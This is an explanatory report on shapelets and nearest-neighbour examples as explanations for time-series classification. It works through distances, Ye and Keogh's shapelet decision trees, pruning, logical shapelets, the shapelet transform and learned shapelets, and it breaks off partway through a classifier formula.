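# Shapelets and labelled examples as explanations of time-series classification

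## Two ways to explain why a time series was classified

Time-series classification assigns a sequence of measurements to one of a fixed set of classes. A program learns from series whose classes are already known, then classifies new ones. The measurements can be almost anything recorded in order. *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023) compared classification methods on public test problems that include heart sounds from a phone (normal, murmur and three other classes), the brightness of stars from NASA's Kepler mission, and the shaking of a car on good and bad asphalt.

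People who have to act on a program's answer often want a reason for it, and reasons are harder to give for time series than for pictures. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) compares time series with a photograph of a rooster. Anyone can check an explanation that points to the comb, but a wiggly line often means little to someone who does not know the field. The review sorts explanations by whether they use single time points, stretches of the series, or whole series. The last two are relevant here. A program can point to a shapelet, a short pattern that it looked for in the new series because the pattern helps to tell the classes apart. Or it can show a labelled example, which is an old series that resembles the new one, together with its class.

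### Series, labels and distances

A time series is an ordered list of numbers, usually taken at equal intervals. The numbers need not be ordered by time, since researchers also trace the outline of a leaf or a shield and treat the result as a series. A class label is the name of the class a series belongs to, and a training set is a collection of labelled series.

Nearly every method below needs a number for how different two series are. The usual choice is Euclidean distance: subtract the two series point by point, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. For series Q and C of length n,

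d(Q, C) = √((q₁ − c₁)² + (q₂ − c₂)² + … + (qₙ − cₙ)²).

Point-by-point comparison pairs the first point of one series with the first point of the other, the second with the second, and so on, so the same bump counts as a difference if it comes a little later in one series. Dynamic time warping lets one point match several points of the other series, so an early peak can line up with a late one. The matching must keep the points in order and pair the first points with each other and the last points with each other. Of the matchings that do this, dynamic time warping picks the one with the smallest total difference. Users often limit how far apart in time two matched points may be; without a limit, the warping is unconstrained.

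Many programs also normalise the data before measuring any distance. They usually use z-normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a series or stretch from every point and divides by the standard deviation. The stretches (0,3,0), (10,13,10) and (0,30,0) become identical because only their shape remains. Ranade (2026), in *PANACHE*, a method for finding repeated patterns in long series, gives the squared distance between two normalised stretches of length m as 2m(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation. Normalisation is unsuitable when the height of a peak separates the classes, because it removes that difference. It also fails on a perfectly flat stretch, whose standard deviation is zero, and Ranade leaves such stretches out.

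The one-nearest-neighbour classifier is one of the simplest uses of a distance. It measures the distance from a new series to every training series and returns the label of the closest. With time warping as the distance, this was the state of the art for years, but it has since been surpassed. Middlehurst and colleagues found that its mean accuracy over 112 datasets was 0.756, against 0.876 for the best method based on shapelets. This gap is little help in judging the two approaches as explanations, because that shapelet method draws thousands of patterns at random from the training data, far more than anyone could look at, and because a more elaborate classifier that compares whole series reached 0.837 in the same test.

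### Patterns inside a series

A subsequence is a contiguous stretch of a time series. A series of length m contains m − l + 1 subsequences of length l, which a program collects by sliding a window along it one point at a time. To compare a short pattern with a long series, the program measures the distance from the pattern to each window of the pattern's length and keeps the smallest. That minimum over all positions is the subsequence distance:

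subsequence distance(T, S) = the smallest value of d(S, W) over all windows W in T with the length of S.

A small distance means that a close match to the pattern occurs somewhere in the series, but it doesn't show where. Middlehurst and colleagues define the distance using z-normalised windows, while Ye and Keogh's *Time Series Shapelets*, the 2009 paper that introduced shapelets, allows any symmetric distance. Its pseudocode sums squared differences without taking the square root, which changes the size of the distances but not their order.

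A motif, which is easy to confuse with a shapelet, is a subsequence that recurs. *Finding Motifs in Time Series* (2002), by Lin, Keogh and colleagues, took the word from computational biology. It defined the leading motif, for a chosen length and tolerance, as the subsequence with the most matches within that tolerance. The definition had to exclude trivial matches, because nearly every window resembles the window one step to its left. Ranade follows a later definition, in which motifs are the windows closest to some other window of the series. Neither definition uses class labels, so a program can search for motifs in a single unlabelled recording.

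A shapelet needs labels. Ye and Keogh formally define it as the subsequence for which a cut-off on the subsequence distance best divides the classes, as measured by information gain. This cut-off is called the split threshold, and a series whose distance falls below it counts as containing the shapelet. Ye and Keogh also describe a shapelet informally as a subsequence that is "in some sense maximally representative of a class". This can mislead, since a shape that every member of a class has is useless if the other class has it too. Recent work has dropped the informal wording, and *INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) calls shapelets "discriminative temporal patterns".

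Ye and Keogh wrote that their work could be regarded as "a form of a supervised motif discovery algorithm", where "supervised" means learning from labels. This describes the search fairly, since shapelet discovery and motif discovery go through the same windows. But they can find quite different patterns, as four very short series show.

### Four series and a query

Suppose the training set has two series of class A, each flat except for one spike, and two of class B, both completely flat. The new series, the query, has one spike, at a different position from the spike in either A series. The values are invented, and the distances use them without normalisation.

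| Series | Label | Values | Euclidean distance to the query | Distance to the query with unconstrained warping | Subsequence distance to (0,3,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | (0,0,3,0,0,0,0,0) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | A | (0,0,0,0,0,3,0,0) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | B | (0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B2 | B | (2,2,2,2,2,2,2,2) | 5.39 | 5.39 | 3 |
| Query | unknown | (0,0,0,3,0,0,0,0) | – | – | 0 |

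The query's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance is B1, so it is classified as B. The query and A1 each have a spike where the other has none, and both mismatches add to the distance, giving √(9 + 9) = 4.24. B1 has no spike, so only the query's spike adds to the distance, giving √9 = 3. A series with a spike in the wrong place is therefore √2 times as far from the query as a series with no spike, whatever the spike's height.

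The pattern (0,3,0) comes from A1. The query has six windows of length three, and their distances to the pattern are 3, 4.24, 0, 4.24, 3 and 3. The smallest is 0, so the query contains the pattern, as do A1 and A2. In B1 every window is (0,0,0), at distance 3, and in B2 every window is (2,2,2), at distance √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Ye and Keogh try only thresholds midway between neighbouring distances. The training series have just two distances, 0 and 3, so the threshold is 1.5. The query's distance of 0 is below the threshold, so its class is A.

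The same four series show that a motif can differ from a shapelet. If we count exact matches of length three, and count each unbroken flat run once, the most common stretch is (0,0,0). This motif occurs in A1, A2 and B1, so it cannot distinguish the A series from B1. The spike occurs only in A1 and A2, so it separates the classes. If the search follows Ranade and ignores flat windows, only the spike and its shifted versions still recur, and the motif and the shapelet are then the same. We need the labels to tell whether a recurring pattern separates the classes.

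With unconstrained time warping, the nearest neighbour also gives A, so the example does not show that shapelets are better. The warping aligns the query's spike with the spike of A1 or A2 without adding any distance. For A1, it is enough to let each point match points up to one place away. Adding one more class A training series with its spike in the fourth place would have had the same effect without any warping.

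We also can't be certain that A is the correct answer. If class A were a fault that produces a spike only at the third or sixth reading, the shapelet would be wrong because it ignores position. Four series are too few to tell whether class A is such a fault.

The two methods also disagree when the series are normalised. B1 and B2 are flat and strictly have no normalised form, but suppose that a program turns every flat stretch into zeros. The query is then 2.83 from both B series and 4.28 from both A series, while the pattern is at a distance of 0 from the A series and 1.73 from the B series.

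### What the user sees

With the Euclidean nearest neighbour, the screen would show the query with the flat line of B1 beside it or overlaid on it, along with B1's label, B, and perhaps the distance, 3. If the training set comes with records, the user could also look up where B1 came from. The user learns exactly which past case decided the class, and can see that it lacks the one feature that stands out in the query, so Ye and Keogh's complaint that the nearest-neighbour method "does not tell us anything about why" an object received its class seems too strong. But the user still has to work out which resemblance counted, because the display doesn't mark it. Here it was the seven flat points. Theissler and colleagues would accept a distance-based classifier as transparent if it can retrieve the most similar series and if the distance is simple enough.

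They consider time warping not simple enough, and left most methods that rely on it out of their review. In the example, the user would see A1 or A2 (which tie at zero) with the label A, and would need another drawing showing which points match to understand why two series with spikes in different places count as identical. The drawing needs only one slanted line for a single spike, but for a recording of several hundred points, with many points matched to one, there is a lot to check by eye.

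With the shapelet, the screen would show the query with its third, fourth and fifth points in colour, the pattern (0,3,0) laid over them, and the short rule "distance 0, below 1.5, therefore A". A tutorial for STUMPY, a time-series analysis library, has a realistic example. Its 50 training recordings, each 150 points long, track the right hand of actors who either draw a gun and point it or only point a finger. The tutorial plots the finger-pointing recordings as one long line and marks a candidate shapelet on it in thick red. The shapelet is 38 points long, about a quarter of the recording it comes from. The code then reduces each recording to one number, its smallest distance to the shapelet, and a decision tree splits the recordings on that number.

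The red stretch shows the user at once where to look, which a pair of whole recordings does not. But the user can't tell from it how good the pattern is. Ten such candidates, tested one at a time in the tutorial, had accuracies on new recordings from 80.7 to 93.3 per cent. In the small example, the user also couldn't learn from the coloured points that the pattern came from A1, where the spike was one place earlier, or that the training series closest overall to the query was labelled B.

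## How a shapelet is found and used in a decision tree

The one-nearest-neighbour classifier was the leading method in 2009. Ye and Keogh did not dispute its accuracy, but they objected that it doesn't show why a series belongs to a class and that it has to store and search every training series. A short pattern and a threshold would take up less space and be quicker to apply.

### Nettles and false nettles

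Ye and Keogh's first example is telling apart two plants, the stinging nettle, *Urtica dioica*, and *Verbena urticifolia*, which is called false nettle because people often mistake it for the stinging nettle. Colour and size vary far more within each species than between the two, so Ye and Keogh used leaf shape, tracing the outline of each leaf and turning it into a series. But the whole outlines differ very little between the species, and insects had bitten pieces out of several leaves. The nearest-neighbour classifier did not do significantly better than guessing on these series, with either Euclidean distance or time warping. Ye and Keogh attributed this to the bites and to differences in stem length, which added more to the distance than the difference between species did.

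The shapelet that Ye and Keogh's search returned is the stretch of outline where the stem meets the leaf. The rule classifies a leaf as a false nettle if any stretch of its outline is less than 5.1 from this shapelet, and as a stinging nettle otherwise. In their summary of the difference, the stem of a stinging nettle joins the leaf at almost 90 degrees and that of a false nettle at a much shallower angle, which anyone can check on a leaf in the hand. A bite elsewhere on the edge does no harm, because the rule ignores the rest of the outline. They report that bitten leaves were still usually classified correctly, but they give no figure and call the example small and contrived.

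The sentence about angles adds a little to the rule, which only tests for the false-nettle pattern. A leaf whose stem had broken off would probably be classified as a stinging nettle, although it has no stem angle to measure. A person added the word "angle" after looking at the matching stretch.

### Searching every window

In principle, any of infinitely many lists of numbers could be a shapelet. Ye and Keogh consider only found shapelets, which are stretches cut unchanged from the training series, because they reason that members of a class presumably share some similar stretches. The user sets a shortest and a longest length, and every stretch whose length is within that range becomes a candidate.

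This produces a great many candidates. A public dataset called Trace has 200 series of 275 points. With lengths from 3 to 275, one series yields 273 windows of length 3, then 272 of length 4, and so on down to a single window of length 275, which makes 37,401. The 200 series together yield 7,480,200. For each candidate, the program does the following:

1. It measures the subsequence distance (the distance at the best-matching position) from the candidate to every training series.
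2. It sorts the series by that distance. The series that the candidate came from is at zero.
3. It tries a cut midway between each pair of neighbouring distances and works out how well each cut separates the classes.
4. If the best of these cuts beats the best found so far, it stores the candidate, with the cut as its split threshold.

Trying only the midpoint between each pair of neighbours is enough, because moving a cut within that gap leaves every series on the same side and so can't change the score. The midpoint also keeps the cut as far as possible from both neighbours.

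For Trace, the first step alone requires computing about 1.5 billion subsequence distances, and Ye and Keogh estimated that the whole search would take three days. They calculated that the number of operations grows in proportion to k²m³ for k series of average length m, counting each comparison of two windows as one operation. In *Logical-Shapelets*, Mueen, Keogh and Young (2011) also counted the arithmetic inside each comparison and got k²m⁴, so doubling the length of the series multiplies the work by sixteen. Pierre Geurts, who looked for local patterns of this kind in 2001, had judged a full search impossible in practice and drew his candidates from one random series per class.

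### Entropy and information gain

The score in the third step is information gain, which Ye and Keogh took from ordinary decision trees. It rests on entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share p(A) of the series in group D belongs to class A and a share p(B) to class B, the entropy of the group is

I(D) = −p(A) log p(A) − p(B) log p(B).

A group with only one class has entropy zero, and an even mixture has the most. A cut divides D into D₁, the series closer to the candidate than the threshold, and D₂, the rest. If these hold shares f(D₁) and f(D₂) of all the series, the gain is the fall in entropy:

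Gain = I(D) − [f(D₁) I(D₁) + f(D₂) I(D₂)].

One line of the 2009 paper omits the square brackets, which would mean adding the last term instead of subtracting it, but the worked calculation subtracts both terms.

Those figures are for ten series, six of class A and four of class B. When the series are sorted by distance to the best candidate so far, the first five are all A. The cut comes after these five, with the four B series and the last A on the other side. The published numbers are calculated with natural logarithms.

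- Before the cut, the entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.6730.
- The near group is all A, so its entropy is 0.
- The far group is four-fifths B, so its entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.5004. It holds half of the series and contributes 0.2502.
- The gain is 0.6730 − 0.2502 = 0.4228.

A perfect separation would have gained the full 0.6730. With base-two logarithms, the gain of 0.4228 would be 0.61, and the candidates would rank the same.

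Information gain depends only on which series fall on each side of the cut, so a candidate that separates the classes by a narrow gap scores the same as one that separates them by a wide gap. Ties are therefore common, especially in small datasets. In the four-series example of the previous section, (0,3,0), (0,0,3) and (0,0,3,0,0) all have distance 0 to both A series and distance 3 or more to both B series, so all three have the highest possible gain.

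When candidates have equal gain, Ye and Keogh suggest choosing the longest, the shortest, or the one with the widest margin between the classes. They treat the choice as minor, and it does not affect accuracy on the training set, where tied candidates do equally well. But it does affect the explanation. The reader might see a spike with flat stretches on both sides or only the run-up to the spike, with no sign that the choice was arbitrary. Mueen and colleagues made the margin part of the definition, so that among candidates with equal gain, the shapelet is the one with the largest difference between the average distance of the far group and that of the near group.

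### Skipping work without losing the best pattern

Ye and Keogh shortened the search in two ways. The first, early abandoning, speeds up the calculation of a single subsequence distance. Only the smallest distance over all windows is needed, so the program can stop computing a window as soon as its running sum of squared differences reaches the smallest total so far. Take the pattern (0,3,0) and the query (0,0,0,3,0,0,0,0) from the previous section. The first window, (0,0,0), gives a total of 9. The second, (0,0,3), is dropped at its second point, where its sum reaches 9. The third matches exactly, with a total of 0, so the remaining three windows are each dropped after one point. The program compares 11 pairs of points instead of 18.

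The second, entropy pruning, drops a candidate before the program has measured all of its distances. Suppose that the best candidate so far has a gain of 0.4228, and that the program has measured another candidate against five of the ten series. The other five could fall anywhere on the line, in 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 10 = 30,240 ways. The program needs to check only two of these, because the gain is highest when all the remaining A series are at one end of the line and all the remaining B series are at the other. In the better of the two cases, the cut puts four A series on one side and the other two A series with the four B series on the other. The mixed group has entropy 0.6365 and holds six-tenths of the series, so the gain is 0.6730 − 0.3819 = 0.2911. This is the highest gain the candidate could reach, and it is below 0.4228, so the program discards the candidate and skips the remaining five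 distance calculations.

This pruning never discards a candidate that would have beaten the current best, though it can discard one that would have tied. It works best when the program alternates between series from the two classes. If the program measured all the A series first, it could not rule out any candidate before reaching the first B series, because perfect separation would still be possible.

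Ye and Keogh timed the search on simulated recordings of lightning, each 2,000 points long. With 160 series, the plain search took about five days. Early abandoning halved the time, entropy pruning cut it more than a hundredfold, and the two together cut it about a thousandfold, to minutes.

Mueen and colleagues later found patterns up to 27 times faster still, in tests on 24 datasets. They stored running totals of the values, their squares and their products, so that a program can get the distance between any two windows with a few subtractions. The memory this needs grows with the square of the series length. They also used the fact that a window and the one a step to its right are nearly the same pattern. If the two are a distance R apart, a series' distances to them differ by at most R. Only series whose distance to the first window is within R of the cut can then change sides. If even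 the most favourable changes would leave the gain too low, the program skips the second window.

### From one pattern to a tree

A single shapelet splits series into only two groups, which is not always enough to separate two classes and never enough to separate three. Ye and Keogh therefore built a decision tree. The program searches the whole training set for the best shapelet, splits the series into two groups by whether their distance to it is below a threshold, and repeats the search within each group. To classify a new series, the program starts at the top of the tree and measures the series' distance to the shapelet there. It goes left if the distance is below the threshold and right otherwise, and repeats this at each shapelet until it reaches an end point with a class label.

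The path through the tree explains a single decision, but some paths contain no matching pattern. Ye and Keogh's tree for heraldic shields tests first for a pattern from Polish shields, then for one from Spanish shields, and labels the rest French. The explanation for a French shield is therefore only that it failed to match two patterns. The stinging nettle is also identified only by a failure to match. A shapelet further down the tree also depends on the tests above it, because the program chose it to separate only the series that reached that point.

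The thresholds are hard to interpret on their own. In a tree for wheat samples they range from 2.48 to 42.8. One reason they vary so much is that a longer pattern has more points at which differences can add up. Mueen and colleagues normalised each window, a step Ye and Keogh had not mentioned, and then divided by the pattern's length to make distances comparable.

The tree is fast because it compares a new series with a few short patterns instead of the whole training set. Ye and Keogh found it about four times as fast as the nearest-neighbour method on hand movements, 3,000 times as fast on arrowheads and 30,000 times as fast on shields. Much of the difference on arrowheads and shields arose because the nearest-neighbour method had to try each outline in every rotation. Ye and Keogh acknowledged that indexing the training data would reduce the difference on shields.

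### Accuracy against the nearest neighbour

Ye and Keogh compared the tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier using Euclidean distance on four problems. Two of them, arrowheads and shields, consist of outlines, and for these the distance allowed for rotation. The other two are Gun/NoGun, which uses the gun-drawing and finger-pointing recordings described in the previous section, and light spectra of Canadian wheat, classified by year of harvest. For Gun/NoGun they used the standard split of the data, whose sizes come from *GunPoint*, the documentation of a software copy of the dataset. The last column gives the difference in percentages as a number of test series.

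| Problem | Classes | Training series | Test series | Shapelet tree | Nearest neighbour | Extra series the tree got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrowheads | 3 | 36 | 175 | 80.0% | 68.0% | 21 |
| Heraldic shields | 3 | 30 | 129 | 89.9% | 82.9% | 9 |
| Gun/NoGun | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.3% | 91.3% | 3 |
| Wheat | 7 | 49 | 726 | 72.6% | 44.1% | 207 |

The wheat result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the Gun/NoGun result easily could be, since it rests on three recordings and a repeat did not reproduce it. *A Shapelet Transform for Time Series Classification* (Lines, Davis and colleagues, 2012) reports 89.3 per cent accuracy on the same problem with its own version of the tree, three fewer recordings correct than the nearest neighbour's 91.3 per cent. This version was not an exact copy, because it normalised every window and set the limits on shapelet length automatically.

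Small differences in accuracy on a single train/test split deserve little weight. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes the public collection that includes Gun/NoGun. It reports that one researcher's accuracies for a standard method differed from the paper's by as much as 6 per cent on some problems, although the method involved no randomness. The difference arose because one side had rounded the data to six decimal places and the other to eight, which was enough to change the accuracies on small test sets.

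Four problems are also too few to show how often a short pattern beats a comparison of whole series. Dau and colleagues, including Keogh, showed how the choice of datasets can mislead by testing a deliberately silly method, which discards the first quarter of every series and then uses Euclidean distance. It beat plain Euclidean distance on all 20 datasets they had picked for the purpose, but on the full 85 it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66. They also warned that beating the nearest-neighbour method is little evidence of why a new method works, because smoothing the data alone can improve nearest-neighbour results a good deal. On one dataset, smoothing cut the nearest-neighbour error rate from 14.8 to about 5.5 per cent.

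Still, for some problems there is a clear reason to expect a short pattern to work best. Dau and colleagues describe recordings of the power used by two freezers in one house, one in the kitchen and one in the garage. The recordings look much alike overall, and the compressor's running time varies widely within each class. But shortly after the fiftieth reading, the power falls at a slightly different rate in the two classes. Dau and colleagues therefore expect a method that can pick out this stretch to do well, and Euclidean nearest neighbour to do poorly.

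The decision tree turned out to be a weak way to use shapelets. Lines and colleagues compared it with seven other classifiers that used shapelets from the same kind of search, and its average rank across 26 problems was 6.27 out of eight. They point out that decision trees tend to overfit, or pick up accidents of the training set, unless someone prunes them or stops their growth early. An exhaustive search adds to this risk because some of its millions of candidates will separate a few dozen series by luck. *Shapelet based time series machine learning*, a software tutorial, lists overfitting and heavy computation as drawbacks of trying every candidate. The tree is no longer competitive in accuracy, and the seven methods that Lee and colleagues compared in 2026 do not include it.

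### Reading the pattern back onto the object

The stronger part of Ye and Keogh's case is what they learned by looking at the shapelets. Each shapelet comes from a known place in a known series, so a program can mark the corresponding part of the leaf, the shield or the video, a technique they call "brushing".

On Gun/NoGun the tree needed only one shapelet, a dip that occurs when the actor has only pointed a finger. It comes about 120 points into the 150-point recording, according to *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018), a review. The curve alone doesn't explain the dip, so Ye and Keogh went back to the video. When an actor with no gun drops her hand to her side, its momentum carries it slightly too far, which they call overshoot, and she has to correct it. With a gun she lowers her hand more carefully, feeling for the holster, and there is no dip. Someone could look for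 this cause in new recordings.

The five best shapelets that Lines and colleagues found all closely matched the 2009 one. Their ten best also included a second group from the other end of the movement, where the arm goes up, and these came from recordings with a gun. The researchers suggest that lifting the prop takes a subtle extra movement. *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations* (2020) describes a quite different kind of classifier that also picked out a small bump at the start and the dip at the end. The tree shows only the dip because one good pattern was enough to divide the training set, so a user could easily conclude that the two movements differ nowhere else.

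It is unclear how far the overshoot applies beyond these recordings, because one woman and one man made all 200 of them in a single session in 2003. Dau and colleagues filmed the same two people again fifteen years later, so we can check whether the dip persists, but not whether other people overshoot.

The shield shapelets were easier to read. The search selected the semicircular bottom of the Spanish shields rather than their right-angled top corners, which French shields also have. The tree also correctly classified a drawing of Charles II's shield that was torn and missing a large part.

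The decision tree for arrowheads first separates Clovis points, an early North American type, by their unnotched hafting area (where the point was fixed to its shaft) and deep concave base. It then picks out Avonlea points by their small notches and shallower concave base. Ye and Keogh consulted two physical anthropologists at their university, Sang-Hee Lee and Taryn Rampley, who confirmed that these features distinguish the types.

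The confirmation means that the search found features specialists recognise, from 36 training outlines and their labels. But it came from two experts, Lee and Rampley, who already knew the types and whom the paper thanks for help with the same dataset. Ye and Keogh did not test whether seeing the shapelets helped people classify arrowheads better, predict the tree's answers, or notice its mistakes, and they did not show anyone the nearest neighbours for comparison. They also do not interpret the six shapelets for the wheat samples, where the tree had its largest lead.

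### Joining patterns with "and" and "or"

Some classes differ in a way that no single pattern can capture. In cricket, an umpire signals a no-ball by holding one arm out at shoulder height and a wide by holding out both. Sensors on the wrists record a sharp rise for each arm that goes up. A no-ball produces one rise and a wide produces two, so checking whether a rise is present can't separate them.

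Mueen and colleagues handled such cases by combining shapelets into "logical shapelets". For an "and" rule, the program measures the distance from a series to each pattern and keeps the largest, which is below the threshold only if every pattern matches. For an "or" rule, it keeps the smallest, so one match is enough. The rest of the search, including the information gain, is unchanged. The program starts with the best single shapelet and looks for another only if some class still has members on both sides of the cut. The new pattern must match a different part of each series from the first, so a rule that requires two rises can't count the same rise twice.

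An "or" rule with no limit on the number of patterns could include one stretch from every training series of a class. It would then separate the training set perfectly without learning anything general about the class. To prevent this, Mueen and colleagues allow at most four patterns per rule, never mix "and" with "or" in the same rule, and use a single threshold for all its patterns.

They tested the method on cricket umpires' signals, on a robot dog walking on carpet or cement, and on two people drawing the same graphical password with a pen. They also used a phone to make a second test set of umpires' signals, including left-handed ones, which the training set lacked. The figures are percentages of test series classified correctly.

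| Classifier | Cricket, original test | Cricket, phone test | Robot dog | Pen password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, Euclidean | 94.89 | 56.25 | 69.55 | 63.36 |
| Nearest neighbour, unconstrained warping | 98.98 | 87.50 | 72.55 | 71.76 |
| Nearest neighbour, limited warping | 94.89 | 75.00 | 69.55 | 74.05 |
| Single shapelets | 44.89 | 48.43 | 93.34 | 60.31 |
| Logical shapelets | 95.91 | 89.06 | 96.34 | 70.23 |

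On the cricket signals, single shapelets did no better than chance. The "and" rule fixed this but did not clearly beat time warping. It led by one recording out of 64 on the phone test and trailed by three out of 98 on the original test. The robot data are the best evidence for short patterns, and there a single shapelet already had most of the advantage. (Mueen and colleagues give 601 training and 20 test series for the robot, but 96.34 per cent of 20 is not a whole number, so the two figures are probably swapped.) For the pen passwords, they write that logical shapelets were more accurate than the nearest-neighbour classifier. Their table supports this only for Euclidean distance, since both forms of time warping did better than logical shapelets.

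The two kinds of rule also produce different explanations. The robot dog's "and" rule combines two moments in its stride when it shifts its weight on carpet, and a program can mark both on any recording that satisfies the rule. The password rule is an "or" over fragments of three turns of the pen, each from a different drawing by the same person. Two genuine drawings may satisfy it at different turns, so they can have different stretches marked even though they get the same label under the same rule.

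## Using many shapelets, and learning them instead of finding them

The shapelet tree searches the training set again at every branch and keeps only one pattern each time. Lines and colleagues searched once, kept many patterns, and left the classification to a separate program. Their method, the shapelet transform, produces a table with a row for each series and a column for each shapelet. Each entry is the subsequence distance between the two. Any ordinary classifier can use this table, and classifying a new series only requires filling in one more row.

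### One scan and a table of distances

The program goes through the training series one at a time. It scores every window of a series, normally by information gain, and sorts the windows from best to worst. Going down the list, it drops any window that overlaps a better one from the same series. It then merges the remaining windows with the best k from the earlier series and keeps the top k.

The program has to score the whole series before it removes any overlaps. Suppose a series has three good windows: points 1 to 10 with a gain of 0.4, points 8 to 17 with 0.5, and points 15 to 24 with 0.6. The middle window overlaps the other two, which don't overlap each other. If the program removed overlaps as it went, it would drop the first window on reaching the second, then the second on reaching the third, leaving only the third. If it sorts the windows by gain first, it keeps the third and first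 and drops only the middle one.

For the four invented series and the query from the start of the report, with k = 3 and no normalisation, the table could look like this:

| Series | Label | Distance to (0,3,0) from A1 | Distance to (0,3,0) from A2 | Distance to (2,2,2) from B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A2 | A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B1 | B | 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
| B2 | B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Query | unknown | 0 | 0 | 3 |

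The Euclidean nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the query B when it compared the raw series. On this table it labels the query A, because the query's row is identical to those of A1 and A2.

The first two columns are also identical. The program checks for overlaps only within a series, so it keeps both the spike from A1 and the spike from A2, and they take the top two places. Several weaker patterns, including (2,2,2), tie for third place.

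The table contains no split thresholds. The program uses a cut-off to score the candidates, but the classifier receives the distances themselves and can treat a distance just above the cut-off differently from a much larger one. The short rule "distance 0, below 1.5, therefore A" can no longer explain the classification, unless the classifier is a decision tree.

Lines and colleagues set k to half the length of the series, which gives 75 patterns for the 150-point Gun/NoGun recordings. They also tried choosing k by testing on held-back parts of the training set. This made little difference on average, ranging from a loss of 0.44 percentage points for the nearest-neighbour classifier to a gain of 1.36 for a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

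Searching once also saves time when a tree would have several branches. On the Trace dataset, the single search took 20 hours, while building the tree took 30. Neither program used entropy pruning, which the researchers had found helped little when there were many classes.

### Accuracy with other classifiers

Moving the search out of the classifier did not reduce accuracy overall. An ordinary decision tree working on the table did better than the original shapelet tree on 12 of the 26 test problems, worse on 12, and the same on two. The improvement came from replacing the tree. A linear support vector machine, which gives each column a weight and adds up the results, had an average rank of 2.8 among the eight classifiers, against 6.27 for the shapelet tree. On Gun/NoGun it classified all 150 test recordings correctly, 16 more than the shapelet tree.

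Lines and colleagues also compared the support vector machine with a nearest-neighbour classifier using time warping, on nine of the problems. The support vector machine did better on four, worse on four and equally well on one. The differences were large in both directions. On FaceFour its accuracy was 98.9 per cent, against 81.8 for warping, but on Adiac it was 31.2, against 61.1. Adiac has 37 classes, and a score that rewards one clean split into two groups may be a poor way to choose patterns for so many. The researchers point out that the comparison favours shapelets, because they had picked the best of their own classifiers for it.

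In *Classification of time series by shapelet transformation*, Hills, Lines and colleagues (2014) extended the tests to 29 datasets. The more complex classifiers, trained on the table, were again more accurate than the shapelet tree. They also found three measures that selected patterns as well as information gain did, in less time.

### Clustering the shapelets to make them readable

A person can follow a tree with one or two patterns, but not a weighted sum of 75. Many of the 75 will be near copies of each other, like the two spikes in the small table. The ten best Gun/NoGun shapelets formed only two groups. Lines and colleagues therefore suggested clustering the shapelets and training the classifier on one from each cluster. Hills and colleagues later clustered the shapelets after the transform and reported that this made the transformed data easier to interpret.

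For Gun/NoGun, a user would then see two patterns instead of ten. If the classifier used only these two representatives, the display includes every pattern behind its decision. If it was trained on all ten columns, the two patterns summarize its inputs, and the weights of the other eight also affected the decision.

### Random and dilated shapelets

Even a single scan is slow on long series. Bostrom, Bagnall and Lines (2016) note in *Evaluating Improvements to the Shapelet Transform* that the transform cannot go through every candidate on the largest problems in the public UCR archive. Fast Shapelets, which smooths and shortens the series before searching, cannot do so either.

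A faster approach is to pick windows at random. Wistuba, Grabocka and Schmidt-Thieme (2015) did this in *Ultra-Fast Shapelets for Time Series Classification* and reported the same prediction quality as existing methods. A window and its neighbour one step away are nearly the same pattern, so a random sample can miss most windows and still include something close to each good one. But random shapelets haven't been tested for whether they separate the classes. The classifier has to sort the useful columns from the useless ones, and a user can't assume that a pattern matters just because it is in the table.

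The Random Dilated Shapelet Transform (RDST), which Guillaume, Vrain and Elloumi published in 2022, draws thousands of windows at random and changes them in two ways. One is dilation, which can leave gaps between the points of a pattern. With a spacing of two, the pattern (0,3,0) is compared with every second point, so its three values span five points of the series. In the series (0,0,3,3,3,0,0,0), which has a broad bump, the closest three neighbouring points are at a distance of 3 from the pattern, but the second, fourth and sixth points match it exactly. A short pattern can therefore detect a slow change. The same dilated pattern also matches the narrow spike in the query, because it skips the points that distinguish a spike from a bump. An accurate display would mark the three matched points separately instead of colouring the whole stretch.

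RDST also records three numbers per shapelet instead of one: the smallest distance, the position of the best match, and the number of windows that match to within a threshold. Recording the position addresses an objection to the four-series example, that the spike might matter only at certain readings. The best match for (0,3,0) starts at the second point in A1, the fifth in A2 and the third in the query, and a classifier with enough data could use these positions. The number of matches could help with the cricket signals, which differ in their number of rises. It is only a rough count, though, because several neighbouring windows may match the same rise.

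### Learning the values of a shapelet

The shapelets described so far all come from training series. In *Learning time-series shapelets* (2014), Grabocka, Schilling, Wistuba and Schmidt-Thieme learned shapelets instead. They treated each value in a shapelet as a number to adjust, and adjusted the shapelets and the classifier together until the errors on the training set were small. Lipiński's lecture notes, *Time Series Classification with Shapelets*, work through the mathematics for two classes.

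Take a shapelet with values s₁ to s_L and a series with values x(1), x(2) and so on. At each starting position j, the program computes the mean squared distance:

D(j) = (1/L) · [(x(j) − s₁)² + (x(j+1) − s₂)² + … + (x(j+L−1) − s_L)²]

The smallest D(j) over all positions plays the part of the subsequence distance. A minimum is awkward for the next steps, which need derivatives, because it has a kink wherever the best position changes. The method therefore uses a soft minimum, a weighted average in which small distances get nearly all the weight:

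M = [D(1)·exp(αD(1)) + … + D(J)·exp(αD(J))] / [exp(αD(1)) + … + exp(αD(J))]

Here J is the number of positions, and α must be a negative number far from zero. For the query and (0,3,0), the six mean squared distances are 3, 6, 0, 6, 3 and 3. With α = −1 the soft minimum is 0.41, and with α = −10 it is zero to many decimal places. With α = 0 it is the plain average, 3.5. With a large positive α it approaches the maximum.

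With K shapelets, a series has K soft minimums, M₁ to M_K. The classifier combines them into a score, z, and turns the score into a probability, p, of class 1:

z = w₀ + w₁M₁ + … + w_K M_K

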